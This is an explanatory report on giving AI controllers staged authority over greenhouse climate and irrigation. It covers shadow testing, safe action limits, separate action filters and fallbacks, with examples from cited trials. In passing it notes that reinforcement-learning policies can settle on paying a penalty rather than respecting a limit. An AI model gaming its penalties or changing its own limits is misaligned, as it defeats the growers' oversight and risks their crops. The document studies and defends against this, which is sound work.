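# Shadow Testing and Safe Action Limits for AI Control of Farm Operations

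## Farm controllers and the stages of handing over control

A farm controller is software that reads sensors and forecasts and chooses settings for farm equipment, such as how warm to keep a greenhouse, how far to open its roof vents, and when to water. Greenhouses have had automatic controls for many years, but these mostly apply settings that a person has chosen. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes how this usually works. The grower plans a climate and irrigation strategy from experience and enters the settings by hand, and a computer runs the equipment to match. AI controllers take over the planning and the choice of settings. Much of the interest in them comes from a shortage of people who can do this work while greenhouses are getting bigger.

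Such software can have very different amounts of authority. It may only log what it would have done, make proposals to the grower, or change the settings itself within tight or loose limits. The cautious approach is to go through these stages in order, using evidence from each to decide whether to move to the next.

### One decision, from sensor to crop

For example, an AI controller in one zone of a tomato greenhouse may eventually control the heating setpoint and the irrigation valve, while the grower runs everything else. A setpoint is a target value, such as 18 °C, for lower-level equipment to maintain. Valves, heaters, vents and fans are actuators, devices that change the physical state of the greenhouse.

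The zone is imaginary, but its irrigation copies the research compartments at Bleiswijk in the Netherlands. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment there in which six algorithms each controlled a crop of potted tomatoes. Each pot has a dripper that delivers 1.2 litres an hour, and the valve always opens for one minute, so one "shot" of water is 20 mL. The algorithm sets only the time between shots. Over a ten-hour day, a plant gets 200 mL with a shot every hour, or 400 mL with a shot every half hour.

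For example, at two in the morning in March, a sensor box at crop height measures 16.6 °C, just above the night setpoint of 16.5 °C, and the forecast is for a cold, clear dawn. Based on these inputs, the controller raises the setpoint to 17.5 °C and sends it to the climate computer, the on-site machine that runs the equipment, which at Bleiswijk works on a five-minute cycle. The climate computer compares the new setpoint with the measured temperature and sends hotter water through the pipes along the floor. The air warms, the sensor box measures the new temperature, and the loop repeats. The warmer night also speeds up the plants' development a little, which changes when the fruit ripens, and the heating bill goes up.

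Control is split into two layers. *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026), a supplier's account of its own climate-control platform, describes an outer optimiser that picks temperature and humidity targets and inner loops that track them, responding three to ten times faster. The inner loops use PID control, the standard feedback formula, which corrects according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. This layering keeps the AI out of second-by-second control, but a climate computer will hold a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one. Some commands bypass the targets, as at Bleiswijk, where the algorithms set the lamps and screens directly, as percentages.

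### Rules, predictive models and learned policies

A rule-based controller applies fixed if-then rules. In a typical set from *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024), a simulation environment for testing greenhouse controllers, the controller heats when the air falls below 19.5 °C in the light period or 16.5 °C in the dark. It opens the roof vents when the air is 5 °C above target or the relative humidity passes 85%. The grower in the example zone uses the same two heating figures. Irrigation rules can be just as short. *Mimir* (2026), a paper on irrigation control with language models, uses one for comparison that waits until the crop has used half of the water it can safely draw from the soil, then refills the soil towards the most it can hold after draining. Much of the appeal of such rules is that anyone can read them and work out what the controller will do, but they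 don't take into account the weather forecast or the price of gas.

Model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead. The controller has a model of the greenhouse, and at each step it searches for the sequence of future settings that gives the lowest predicted cost over a fixed horizon of N steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} J(u,\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x}_{i+1}=f(\hat{x}_i,u_i,\hat{p}_i),\;\; \hat{x}_i\in X,\;\; u_i\in U$$

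Here u is the setting, x̂ the predicted state of the greenhouse, p̂ the forecast weather, f the model, and X and U the permitted ranges of states and settings. The controller applies only the first setting, u₀, then measures again and repeats the calculation. The permitted ranges make this method attractive for safety, but they can be either hard or soft limits. Fink, Daniels and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based model identification for greenhouse climate control*, built an MPC for the vents of a greenhouse in Almería, Spain, using neural networks trained on 81 days of its data. The wind-speed limit on the vents was hard, so the search could not choose a setting that broke it. The temperature and humidity bounds were soft, so breaking them only added a penalty. In simulation, the humidity stayed within its bounds 81% of the time, which is perhaps close to the best a controller could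 do with only vents.

Reinforcement learning (RL) moves the heavy calculation to an earlier date. A training program runs a simulated greenhouse over and over, scores each step, and adjusts a policy, which is a function from sensor readings to settings, until the total score stops improving. In GreenLight-Gym the score at step k is

$$r_k = r_k^{\text{profit}} - r_k^{\text{penalty}}$$

where the penalty grows with the distance by which temperature, CO₂ or humidity lies outside its permitted range. A penalty of this kind is a price, and training can settle on a policy that pays it. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) names the harm that such violations could do to crops as a major barrier to using RL in real greenhouses. The total score is also hard to interpret, as *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement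 Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) points out, because a grower wants to know what the controller did with the heating and the screens to earn it.

MPC with a detailed crop model needs so much computation that it can only plan a short way ahead, so it undervalues fruit that will ripen next month. RL can take next month into account, but a policy may do badly in weather that its training did not contain. Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*. A learned policy accounted for long-term effects, and an MPC with a one-hour horizon refined its choices. On 25 weather records held back from training, the combination scored 54% above the learned policy alone and 80% above MPC with the same horizon. Each test covered one simulated day, and the same model served as both greenhouse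 and predictor, so these results are weak evidence of how the combination would perform over a season in a real greenhouse.

Language models are a recent addition to these methods, mostly as advisers. All of these controllers can output a number for the heating setpoint or the shot interval, and the stages of handover apply to any of them.

### Minutes for the air, weeks for the crop

A change to the heating affects the air temperature within minutes, but the crop responds over weeks, and a tomato takes roughly 40 to 60 days to develop. The grower can therefore soon tell whether the controller can hold a temperature, but has to wait weeks to find out whether it chose the right one.

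Heat damage to tomato pollen is one example. In *Long-Term Mild Heat Causes Post-Mitotic Pollen Abortion*, Xu, Jansma and colleagues (2022) grew tomato plants in climate cabinets at 25 °C by day and 19 °C by night, and moved some to 33 °C by day and 27 °C by night for a few days. Two days of heat did no significant damage, but three or four days greatly reduced the share of viable pollen when the heat ended 8 to 11 days before the flower opened. For the first five days after a four-day warm spell, the developing pollen looked much the same under the microscope as pollen from unheated plants.

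Adding the two delays suggests that fruit missing because of that warm spell would leave a gap in the harvest about seven to ten weeks later. This timing is a calculation, as Xu and colleagues measured pollen in a miniature variety and did not weigh a harvest. By then the controller, which makes a decision every five minutes, will have made many thousands more, and the weather will have changed, so tracing the loss back to one spell in spring takes good records and some luck.

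In the cherry tomato experiment that Hemming and colleagues describe, staff measured stem growth, stem thickness and the rate of new fruit clusters every week on ten sample plants. Such measurements can reveal trouble long before harvest, though the final yield remains uncertain. Irrigation faults show up sooner. A potted plant that gets no water will wilt within days, and the moisture reading should fall before then if the sensor works.

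### Four stages of authority

In shadow mode, the controller receives live data and logs what it would do, but none of its output reaches the equipment. In recommendation mode, it proposes each action and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. A bounded autopilot can act without prior approval, but it can take only listed actions within fixed limits. Wider autonomy adds actions to the list, loosens the limits or allows the controller to work under more conditions.

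| Stage | Who decides | Who can stop an action | What evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The grower | Nobody needs to, since nothing reaches the equipment | Whether the software copes with live data; where its choices differ from the grower's |
| Recommendation mode | The grower, after seeing the proposal | The grower, before it happens | Which proposals an expert accepts, edits or rejects, and how the zone responds to those carried out |
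| Bounded autopilot | The controller, within limits set by people | Checking software, before it happens; the grower, by switching the controller off | What happens when the controller's own actions shape its next readings |
| Wider autonomy | The controller, towards goals set by people | The same, though the grower may notice later | Performance across seasons, weather and equipment faults |

In the example zone at two in the morning, a shadow controller would log "17.5 °C" while the heating stayed at 16.5 °C. A recommending controller would need somebody awake to answer, which is one practical reason recommendation suits decisions that can wait, such as how to apply fertiliser. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) describes recommendation mode on winter wheat at two commercial farms and two trial plots in the 2025–26 season. The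 grower stated the coming weeks' needs in ordinary language, and a language model proposed a new split of the nitrogen doses. The model could lower the season's total nitrogen but not raise it, and it had to keep each dose within the grower's limit. An agronomist confirmed, changed or rejected every proposal before it went back to the grower.

Suppliers and researchers divide the stages differently. Vakhnovskyi describes four levels: alarms only, recommendations with a confidence score, automatic changes within bounds the operator sets (such as 2 °C either side of the planned temperature), and full optimisation. None of these is a shadow stage. The first tests whether the software can spot a fault, which is a different skill from choosing a setpoint. *Classification framework for autonomous greenhouses*, by the climate-computer maker Priva, grades logistics, crop handling, crop growing and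 overall strategy separately before giving a greenhouse an overall level. Separate grades also make sense within a single zone, where the software can control the irrigation valve automatically while still only recommending heating setpoints.

The order of the stages is largely agreed. In the Dutch AGROS project, Wageningen University & Research and private companies developed algorithms for running greenhouse crops remotely. The researcher interviewed in the university's *For autonomous cultivation you need not only data but also trust* said the next phase would first help growers use data to make decisions, before taking further steps towards full autonomy.

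There is much less agreement on how long to stay at each stage. Vakhnovskyi allows full optimisation only after at least three complete growth cycles with documented outcomes, but doesn't specify how good those outcomes must be. Three cycles would take seven or eight months for the potted tomatoes at Bleiswijk, whose cycle took 70 to 80 days, and three years for winter wheat.

### Why the handover is hard

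A greenhouse grows only a handful of crops a year, so its control software can't be tested as quickly as software that reaches thousands of users within hours. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates this difficulty with a site of four greenhouse compartments, where each crop occupies its compartment for 180 days. A year has room for about two waves of planting, or eight finished crops. These amount to fewer than eight independent trials, because the crops in a wave share the same weather. The software running the site can't reset a crop. It can only let the crop continue or destroy it, and it receives the profit figure only at the end.

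Ding and Feng had three low-cost language models run this site for a simulated year and then recommend one set of climate settings. The recommendations earned between 28.02 and 29.62 euros per square metre on average. A standard grower setting, chosen without any experiments, earned 29.34. A conventional optimisation program that started from the grower setting and searched close to it reached 33.62. The program had advantages that the language models lacked, most importantly its starting point, so the comparison does not show how well language models perform in general. It does suggest that a controller with so few trials should start from what the grower already does. Being able to read sensor data while the crops grew did not improve any of the final recommendations.

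The remaining difficulty, which would persist even with plenty of crops, is that shadow mode doesn't test the effects of following the controller's advice. Suppose the moisture probe in the example zone has drifted and reads too wet. In shadow mode, the controller logs "no water needed" at ten and eleven o'clock every day for a month. The grower's schedule waters the plants anyway, so the pots stay moist and the entries look harmless. If the controller ran the valve, each skipped watering would leave the pots drier for the next decision, while the probe kept reading wet. The shadow log would not reveal this problem, because none of its entries started from a dry pot.

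Recommendation mode hides the fault in another way. A grower who sees limp leaves will reject the advice and water the plants. The harvest then depends on both the grower's and the controller's decisions, so it may be good despite the fault.

At Bleiswijk, the teams had about a month to test their remote control, the last two weeks with the crop in place, before they lost access to their software. One algorithm timed irrigation using a scale that weighed some of the pots, and the number of pots on the scale was meant to change as the plants were moved further apart. Maree and colleagues report that this disrupted the algorithm, which stopped irrigating completely, and the team had to step in. A shadow test in which the staff spaced and watered the plants on their own schedule could easily have missed this problem.

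## Choosing which actions to automate and setting their limits

A rule requiring some water every day would have kept the pots at Bleiswijk moist, even while the algorithm was misreading its scale. Rules like this define the safe action envelope, the set of actions a controller may take in a given state, including limits on their size, rate of change and running total. Before setting limits, the grower has to decide which actions to automate, because some are too poorly understood or too hard to undo for a limit to make them safe.

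### Listing the actions

The list starts with every setpoint the software could change and every valve, lamp or screen it could command directly. Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *AGROS*, give an example from a cucumber trial in which growers, a digital twin and a reinforcement learning policy each ran a compartment. (A digital twin is a simulation of a particular greenhouse and crop, kept in step with its measurements.) The growers controlled heating, lighting, CO₂, screens, irrigation, fruit pruning, leaf picking and the choice of equipment for reaching a setpoint. The digital twin controlled all of these except leaf picking and the choice of equipment. The learned policy set only heating, lighting, CO₂ and screens, and for the first three weeks, before the plants had set fruit, its compartment copied the growers' settings.

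"Heating setpoint" is too broad an entry in a list of automated actions. A useful entry names the crop and variety, the growth stage, the units and the range, because a temperature that suits a fruiting plant may not suit a seedling. The list should also cover doing nothing. Irrigation needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because a valve that stays shut all day affects a potted plant as much as one that opens too often.

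### Five questions for each action

1. Do trials on this crop, at this growth stage, show how it responds to different doses?
2. Can the farm measure the effect, and how soon?
3. Can a later action reverse it?
4. If the action is wrong, how soon does harm begin?
5. Is there a safe default that the equipment can return to without anyone having to make a decision?

The answers about measurement and harm have to be considered together, because someone can correct a mistake if a measurement reveals it before the harm begins. Otherwise, the limit alone has to prevent the harm. With heating, a wrong air temperature can be detected in time to correct it, but damage to tomato pollen can't.

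Reversing an action means restoring the crop, which is harder than restoring the setting. Vakhnovskyi's platform logs the old and new values of every automatic change so that an operator can undo it. After a week of warm nights, the operator can restore the old temperature setpoint, but the plants will still be slightly further along in their development.

The table applies the questions to five common actions in a greenhouse. Several answers are judgements, and they would change with the crop.

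| Action | Known response to dose? | Measurable effect? | Reversible? | Harm begins | Safe default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation volume | Partly; depends on variety and stage | Yes, within hours, from pot weight, moisture and drainage | Mostly, if caught before wilting | Within days, sooner in hot weather | The grower's watering schedule | Automate within limits |
| Heating setpoint | Fairly well for the main crops | Air in minutes, crop in weeks | The air, yes; development, no | Three or four days for tomato pollen in strong heat; hours near freezing | The grower's fixed setpoints | Automate, with a limit on the running total |
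| Nutrient strength | Partly | Feed accurately, root zone roughly | Slowly, by changing the feed | Days to weeks | The grower's recipe | Recommend only, until trials cover the crop |
| Day length | Well, in crops that flower by it | Lamp hours exactly, flowering after weeks | No | Possibly after a few wrong nights | The grower's timetable | Exclude |
| Pesticide spraying | For approved doses, yes | Pest counts, after a delay | No | At once, for beneficial insects | Not spraying, but only for a short time | Exclude; a person decides |

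Day length is a poor candidate for automation, even though its effects are well understood. Chrysanthemum growers give young plants long days to build stem, then shorten the days to start flowering. Wageningen's chrysanthemum experiment cut the light from 20 hours a day to 11 hours 45 minutes. If a controller made that switch a week early, lengthening the days again would not recover the missing stem length.

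Not spraying is a reasonable default only for a short time. A pest can usually be left alone for a day while someone inspects the crop, but leaving it for a fortnight may mean losing the harvest. Dieleman and colleagues list pests and disease, nutrient management and product quality among the things that current greenhouse models don't describe in enough detail, which counts against automating both spraying and nutrient strength.

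### What counts as well studied

Irrigation volume has only a "partly" in the table, and the Wageningen chrysanthemum trial shows why. In autumn 2023, Dieleman and colleagues grew two varieties, Baco and Bonus, in containers on twelve tables, with a dripper for every plant. Every plant received the full amount of water until the short days began, so that it could root properly. From then on, half of the tables received 25% less water at each irrigation. Each combination of variety and watering had three tables.

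The reduced watering had no significant effect on stem length or total fresh weight, the traits that largely determine the price. Leaf area was almost the same, at 926 cm² per plant compared with 942 cm² with full watering. Dieleman and colleagues conclude that growers can cut irrigation somewhat without harming the crop.

However, a high-quality shoot had to weigh at least 90 g, and only 54% of Baco shoots reached that weight with less water, compared with 67% with the full amount. That is about a fifth fewer high-quality shoots. The average weight can stay nearly the same while many shoots fall from just above 90 g to just below it, which matters to a grower who sells by grade.

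Dieleman and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance, and three tables are too few to tell. Suppose the shoot weights of tables given the same water have a standard deviation of 5%. Comparing three tables with three others would then detect a true loss four times out of five only if the loss were about 15% or more. An experiment of this size could therefore find no significant effect even when the loss is one that most growers would want to avoid.

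The experiment also tested only one dose in one season, and it provides no evidence on extra water, cuts during rooting, or a hot July. Before calling an irrigation range well studied, a grower would want trials of several doses above and below normal, on the same variety and growth stage, with enough replicates to detect the smallest loss that matters and with the harvest graded the way the buyer grades it. On many crops, few actions will meet that standard. Where the evidence falls short, the grower can shrink the range to what trials have covered or keep the action in recommendation mode. For Baco in short days, even a 20% cut looks doubtful until somebody repeats the experiment with more tables.

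### The IOGRUCloud limits

In Vakhnovskyi's account of IOGRUCloud, the software may on its own move the temperature by up to 2 °C either side of the grower's plan, the humidity by 5%, the irrigation volume by 20% and the nutrient strength by 0.3 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). This unit measures electrical conductivity, which rises with the amount of dissolved fertiliser. The software may not change the day length or move the crop to its next growth stage, because Vakhnovskyi regards the effects on the plants as irreversible.

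He proposes these limits and reports using the platform, but he didn't test the limits separately. He doesn't explain why he chose 2 °C or 20%, compare wider limits with narrower ones, or count how often the software reached them. His results cover the whole platform at more than 30 sites, where energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 30 to 38%. These are before-and-after comparisons by the company's founder. The "before" period could be as short as three months, so seasonal differences may explain part of the change. One site in Illinois went from three crop losses a year to none, which offers some reassurance that the limits aren't reckless, but any of the platform's other features could have been responsible.

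The limits also need to be more precise before anyone could enforce them. A humidity limit of "5%" could mean five percentage points or 5% of the planned value, which is less than three points when the planned humidity is 55%. The nutrient limit allows a change of 0.3 mS/cm, but Vakhnovskyi lists the root-zone probes as accurate to 10%, which is also 0.3 mS/cm at a reading of 3 mS/cm. A separate sensor measures the feed to within 2%, so the controller can confirm what it sent, but a single root-zone probe could hardly detect whether the change reached the roots.

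### Provable, heuristic and dynamic envelopes

Vakhnovskyi calls the ranges "proven-safe envelopes", but his proof covers only how well the inner control loops track a setpoint, not whether the setpoint suits the crop.

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, explains that a provable envelope requires full knowledge of how the system behaves. His example is a rule that each self-driving car keep far enough back to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys, none of them collide. A greenhouse can have a similar guarantee for how much water it delivers. With 20 mL shots, as at Bleiswijk, a limit of 24 a day means each pot gets at most 480 mL, provided that the valve closes and the dripper is sound. The effect of 480 mL on the crop can't be proven in the same way.

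A heuristic envelope is a fixed barrier that doesn't depend on a model of the system. Manheim's example is the circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which limits how far prices can move. The 2 °C limit is also a heuristic envelope, so although it may well be sensible, it provides a much weaker guarantee.

In a dynamic envelope, the limits change with the circumstances. Software monitors for unusual changes, and people revise the limits at their own pace without having to approve each action. Manheim knew of no working system of this kind in 2018, and presented the idea as a stopgap that would reduce the risks of AI, but not enough to make it safe.

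There is a strong case for dynamic temperature limits because the right temperature depends on the light. Estidamah's *Effect of temperature on yield of tomato*, guidance from a Saudi agricultural research centre, recommends an average of around 17 °C in poor light and around 22 °C in abundant light. A fixed band of 2 °C either side of 19.5 °C would exclude both. Climate computers can already adjust setpoints to the light. In the standard regime used for comparison in Körner's *Crop based climate regimes for energy saving in greenhouse cultivation* (2003), the vents' daytime setpoint rises by 0.5 °C for every extra 100 watts per square metre of sunlight between 400 and 800. The controller's band can move with such setpoints, but it still needs fixed outer bounds because a faulty light sensor would move the band too.

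### Size, rate, running total and combinations

A limit on size restricts one action or one day's total, such as 2 °C either side of the plan. Under that limit, a controller that decides every five minutes could still jump from 2 °C below the plan to 2 °C above it and back again all night. A limit on the rate of change prevents this. If the setpoint may move by only 0.1 °C at each decision, a change of 2 °C takes at least 100 minutes, which gives the pipes time to respond and the grower time to notice. Rate limits also protect machinery. Vakhnovskyi requires cooling compressors to run for at least five minutes once started and stay off for at least three once stopped.

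A limit on the running total restricts what small deviations can add up to. Körner designed one for temperature, based on the finding that slow processes in the plant respond to the average over several days. His regime lets the temperature wander within each day but steers the six-day average back to the plan. With the same planned temperature every day, the target for the sixth day is

$$T_6 = 6\,T_{\text{plan}} - \sum_{i=1}^{5} T_i$$

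If the plan is 19 °C and the first five days averaged 19.3 °C, the sixth day should average 17.5 °C. If they averaged 21 °C, the formula gives 9 °C, which would be worse than the original error. Körner gradually tightens the heating and venting limits as the average drifts, to make a large deviation less likely to build up.

Such a total lets warm and cold days cancel out, which works for tracking crop development but not injury. Four very hot days followed by four cool ones can average out to the planned temperature and still kill the crop's pollen. Extremes therefore need a separate count that cool weather doesn't reduce. In one of Körner's examples, the greenhouse may rise above 30 °C for a limited time. Half an hour at 34 °C uses up the whole allowance, and temperatures between 30 and 34 °C use it up more slowly. Once it is used up, the limit drops to 30 °C for six hours while the plants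 recover. Körner says that many of the assumptions behind his regimes are arbitrary, so the method is more useful than the specific numbers.

Programmers can also train a controller to keep a running total within a limit. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes a "violation budget", which limits the total amount by which the climate strays outside its permitted ranges, counting both how far and for how long. During training, the penalty for straying rises when the controller exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. This controls the average over many simulated crops but can't guarantee that one real crop will stay within budget, so the farm still needs to keep its own running total.

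Combinations matter because separate limits can all permit a push in the same direction. Vakhnovskyi's platform steers by vapour pressure deficit (VPD), the gap between the water vapour in the air and the most it could hold at that temperature. A larger gap dries the leaves faster. He calculates it in kilopascals from the temperature T and relative humidity RH:

$$\text{VPD} = 0.61094\,\exp\!\left(\frac{17.625\,T}{T+243.04}\right)\left(1-\frac{RH}{100}\right)$$

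At 24 °C and 55% humidity, the vapour pressure deficit (VPD) is 1.34 kPa. Raising the temperature by 2 °C increases it by 13%, and lowering the humidity by 5 points increases it by 11%. Doing both raises it by 25% to 1.68 kPa, though each setting is still within its own limit. The controller could also cut the water by 20% and strengthen the fertiliser, which makes water harder for the roots to take up. The platform's VPD target would normally keep the controller from combining these changes, but the listed limits allow it.

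People are bad at judging such combinations by eye. Vakhnovskyi says 25.5 °C with 52% humidity has the same VPD as 24 °C with 55%, but by his own formula the VPD is 17% higher at the warmer setting. Humidity there would have to be about 59% for the two to match. It is safer to have the software calculate the VPD and limit it directly.

All of these limits depend on a reference that the controller can't alter. A limit of 20% below the grower's plan allows only a modest cut, but a limit of 20% below the previous day's amount would let the controller reduce the plant's water to a third of the original amount in five days. The controller should therefore be unable to change either the plan or the limits, as in *Mimir*, where the language model can't expand the set of permitted irrigation actions. Separate software then has to enforce the limits.

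### Thirty days at two degrees above plan

Suppose the controller in the example tomato zone keeps the greenhouse 2 °C above plan, day and night, for 30 days. It never breaks the daily limit, but it adds 60 degree-days, where one degree-day is one degree above plan for one day.

Growers usually count degree-days from a crop's base temperature, below which it stops developing. *Flowering Mechanisms and Environmental Stimuli for Flower Transition*, a review of greenhouse flowers, explains this threshold. The two regimes differ by 60 on either count, as long as both stay above the base temperature.

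Hemming and colleagues' cherry tomatoes formed 1.1 fruit clusters a week at an average of 19 °C and 1.47 at 24 °C, with a roughly linear increase in between. Moving from 19 to 21 °C would therefore add about 0.15 clusters a week, or 0.6 per stem over 30 days. Photosynthesis changes little over this range, but the plant burns more sugar to maintain itself, so the likely result is more but smaller fruit, which may sell for less. In any one week, the grower would count about 1.25 clusters instead of 1.1 and could easily put the difference down to chance.

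The heating bill would also rise. In Körner's simple model, a greenhouse loses 8 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, or 4 with an energy screen closed. A greenhouse kept two degrees warmer for 30 days would therefore lose an extra 6 to 12 kilowatt-hours per square metre, and in dull weather the heating pipes would have to supply most of that.

A limit of 10 degree-days on the running total would stop this on the fifth day. The table gives a possible envelope for the zone, assuming the grower plans 400 mL of water a day. The figures are illustrative, and a grower would have to justify each one for the crop.

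| Limit | Heating setpoint | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Within 2 °C of plan | 320 to 480 mL per plant per day |
| Rate of change | 0.1 °C per five-minute decision | 15 to 60 minutes between daytime shots |
| Running total | 10 degree-days above or below plan | 400 mL above or below plan over any ten days |
| Combination | No increase that takes VPD more than 15% above plan | No cut below plan while VPD is above plan |

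### How wide to set the limits

Narrow limits reduce the benefit of using a controller. In *Temperature Integration on a 24-Hour Base*, Rijsdijk and Vogelezang let the temperature vary within a band and corrected the average over each day, which saves fuel by using warmth from the sun. In trials on pot plants, roses and sweet peppers, a 4 °C band saved 8% of the energy over a year, and an 8 °C band saved 18%. They found no effect on yield or quality with bands of 4 °C or less.

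A 4 °C band centred on the plan is the same as Vakhnovskyi's 2 °C either side, so Rijsdijk and Vogelezang's result is probably the best support available for his figure. But they kept the daily average on target, which his limit doesn't require. Their result supports letting the temperature vary by up to 2 °C from the plan, but not holding it 2 °C off for a month.

Tomato trials found savings of a similar size. AHDB's *Enhancing the performance of temperature integrating climate control strategies*, a project for British growers, recorded savings of 8.4% in 2002 and 5.9% in 2003 on a commercial nursery. In *Impact of Temperature Integration Under Greenhouse on Energy Use Efficiency*, Truffault, Fifel and colleagues saved about 22% during the treatment period in the first year and 8.6% in the second, when they used colder settings for longer. Yield didn't fall, but the plants had about 11%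 less leaf area, which would worry a grower who planned to keep the crop for many more months.

These savings are useful but don't justify much risk. Vakhnovskyi puts energy for climate control at 20 to 50% of the operating costs of an indoor farm or greenhouse. Saving 8% of that energy cost would cut operating costs by 1.6 to 4%, and a yield loss of a few per cent would cancel the gain.

Widening limits also brings diminishing returns in some settings. In Körner's simulated year of tomatoes, savings reached 23% when the temperature could vary by 6 °C either side of the plan, but they rose less than in proportion to the width of the range. This was partly because humidity control opened the vents or turned on the heating when the temperature alone didn't require it. Widening one limit may therefore achieve little until the grower has looked at the others.

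In an indoor farm lit only by lamps, a wider gap between day and night temperatures can fail to save energy. *Energy Consumption of Plant Factory with Artificial Light* (2024) reports calculations for a small lettuce unit in four American cities. Changing from 23 °C by day and 19 °C by night to 25 °C and 16 °C raised the energy used per kilogram of lettuce by about 3%. In Phoenix, cooling and heating used slightly less energy, but the lettuce grew less for the same lamp power, and the lamps used most of the electricity.

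Tighter limits can also reduce profit. In the simulated lettuce greenhouse, adding only the violation budget reduced violations by 19% and profit by 6.3%. Further changes to the controller brought profit back to about its original level. Very narrow limits also keep the controller close to the grower's plan, so it will produce roughly the grower's harvest whether its own decisions are good or bad.

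Narrow limits are the better starting point for a controller with little track record, because a grower can widen them later but can't recover a lost crop. Google made the same choice when it moved its data centre cooling from AI advice to direct AI control. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the company restricted the system to a narrower range than it might have used, accepted smaller energy savings as a result, and planned to widen the range later. A data centre shows the effect of a cooling decision far sooner than a tomato crop does, so a farm should expect to widen its limits more slowly.

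Operators can use the controller's log to decide which limits to widen first. If the heating setpoint is at its lower limit for most of the winter, that limit is probably increasing fuel use, and a trial lowering it by half a degree may be worthwhile. If the setpoint rarely comes near the limit, widening the limit would add risk for almost no gain.

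## Checking each action before it is carried out

An action filter enforces the safe action envelope. It is a separate program between the controller and the equipment that checks every proposed action against the envelope and passes, changes or blocks it. In the example tomato zone, the controller proposes at 2:00 a.m. to raise the heating setpoint from 16.5 to 17.5 °C. This is within 2 °C of the plan, but the zone's rate limit allows a change of only 0.1 °C every five minutes, so the filter sends 16.6 °C to the climate computer. If the controller keeps proposing 17.5 °C, the setpoint will reach it at 2:45 a.m.

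Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before a collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up. The system had no information about why the aircraft was diving. It used the aircraft's state and a recovery manoeuvre that engineers had prepared in advance. A farm's filter can work the same way with any kind of controller.

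### The six steps

1. **Validate the inputs.** The filter checks that each reading is recent, physically possible and consistent with the others, and that the proposal is a number in the right units.
2. **Compute the allowed range.** It works out the smallest and largest action that satisfy all the limits at once, on size, rate of change, running total and combinations.
3. **Pass or change the proposal.** A proposal inside the range goes through unaltered. The filter moves any other proposal to the nearest permitted value.
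4. **Predict the result.** A simple model estimates the state of the soil or air after the action.
5. **Fall back if needed.** If an input has failed, the range is empty or the prediction breaks a limit, a fallback controller chooses the action. This is a simple, trusted rule, such as the grower's watering schedule.
6. **Log the decision.** The record holds the readings, the original proposal, the allowed range, the limit that applied, the predicted result and the action taken.

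The usual name for step 3 is clipping. For a proposal u and a range from u_min to u_max, the filter applies

$$u_{\text{applied}} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u)\big)$$

Step 4 is necessary because an action can satisfy every limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't stop it in time. A greenhouse at 29 °C on a clear morning, with a limit of 30 °C and the vents already fully open, is in a similar position. A filter that only compares the present temperature with the limit would act too late.

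The log should keep the original proposal as well as the action taken. Without both, nobody can count how often the filter intervened, which is one of the conditions for giving the controller more authority. Comparing each of the filter's predictions with the next day's reading gives an early warning that its model or one of its sensors is wrong.

### The irrigation gate in Mímir

In irrigation, for example, the allowed range follows from how much water the soil can hold. Field capacity is the most water the soil holds after draining. The wilting point is the level below which plants can't draw enough water. Allowable depletion is the share of the water between these two levels that the crop can use before its growth suffers. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) lists suggested values of 50% for fruit trees and maize and 30% for potatoes.

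With field capacity FC, wilting point WP and allowable depletion p, the driest acceptable level is

$$L = FC - p\,(FC - WP)$$

Ding instead adds the percentage to the wilting point. Both methods give the same answer at 50%, the value he used for almonds, but his version would set the limit for potatoes much too low.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, use field capacity as the upper limit in their irrigation controller built on a language model. Each day the software calculates the largest permitted dose from the water now in the soil, S, and the forecast rain that the soil should retain, P:

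$$I_{\max} = \max(0,\ FC - S - P)$$

All quantities are depths in millimetres, and 1 mm equals one litre per square metre. The floor at zero applies on days when the soil is already full or rain will fill it.

Before the language model's proposed dose reaches this gate, a program simulates the result, and the model can revise the dose for up to three rounds. Ordinary software then evaluates a set of doses around the final proposal, always including zero and a full refill. It picks the dose with the fewest predicted violations, breaking ties by lowest cost. The gate then clips that dose to the permitted range. The language model affects which doses the software considers, but it can't send a command to a valve.

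Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the design by replaying recorded weather and soil data from potato and maize fields in three American states. Removing the limit on the dose raised their penalty score, a weighted sum of simulated irrigation, water stress, runoff and drainage, from 147.2 to 259.9, while average water use barely changed. This suggests the limit mattered on a few bad days rather than every day. The researchers don't report the weights, so readers can't convert the increase into a loss of crop.

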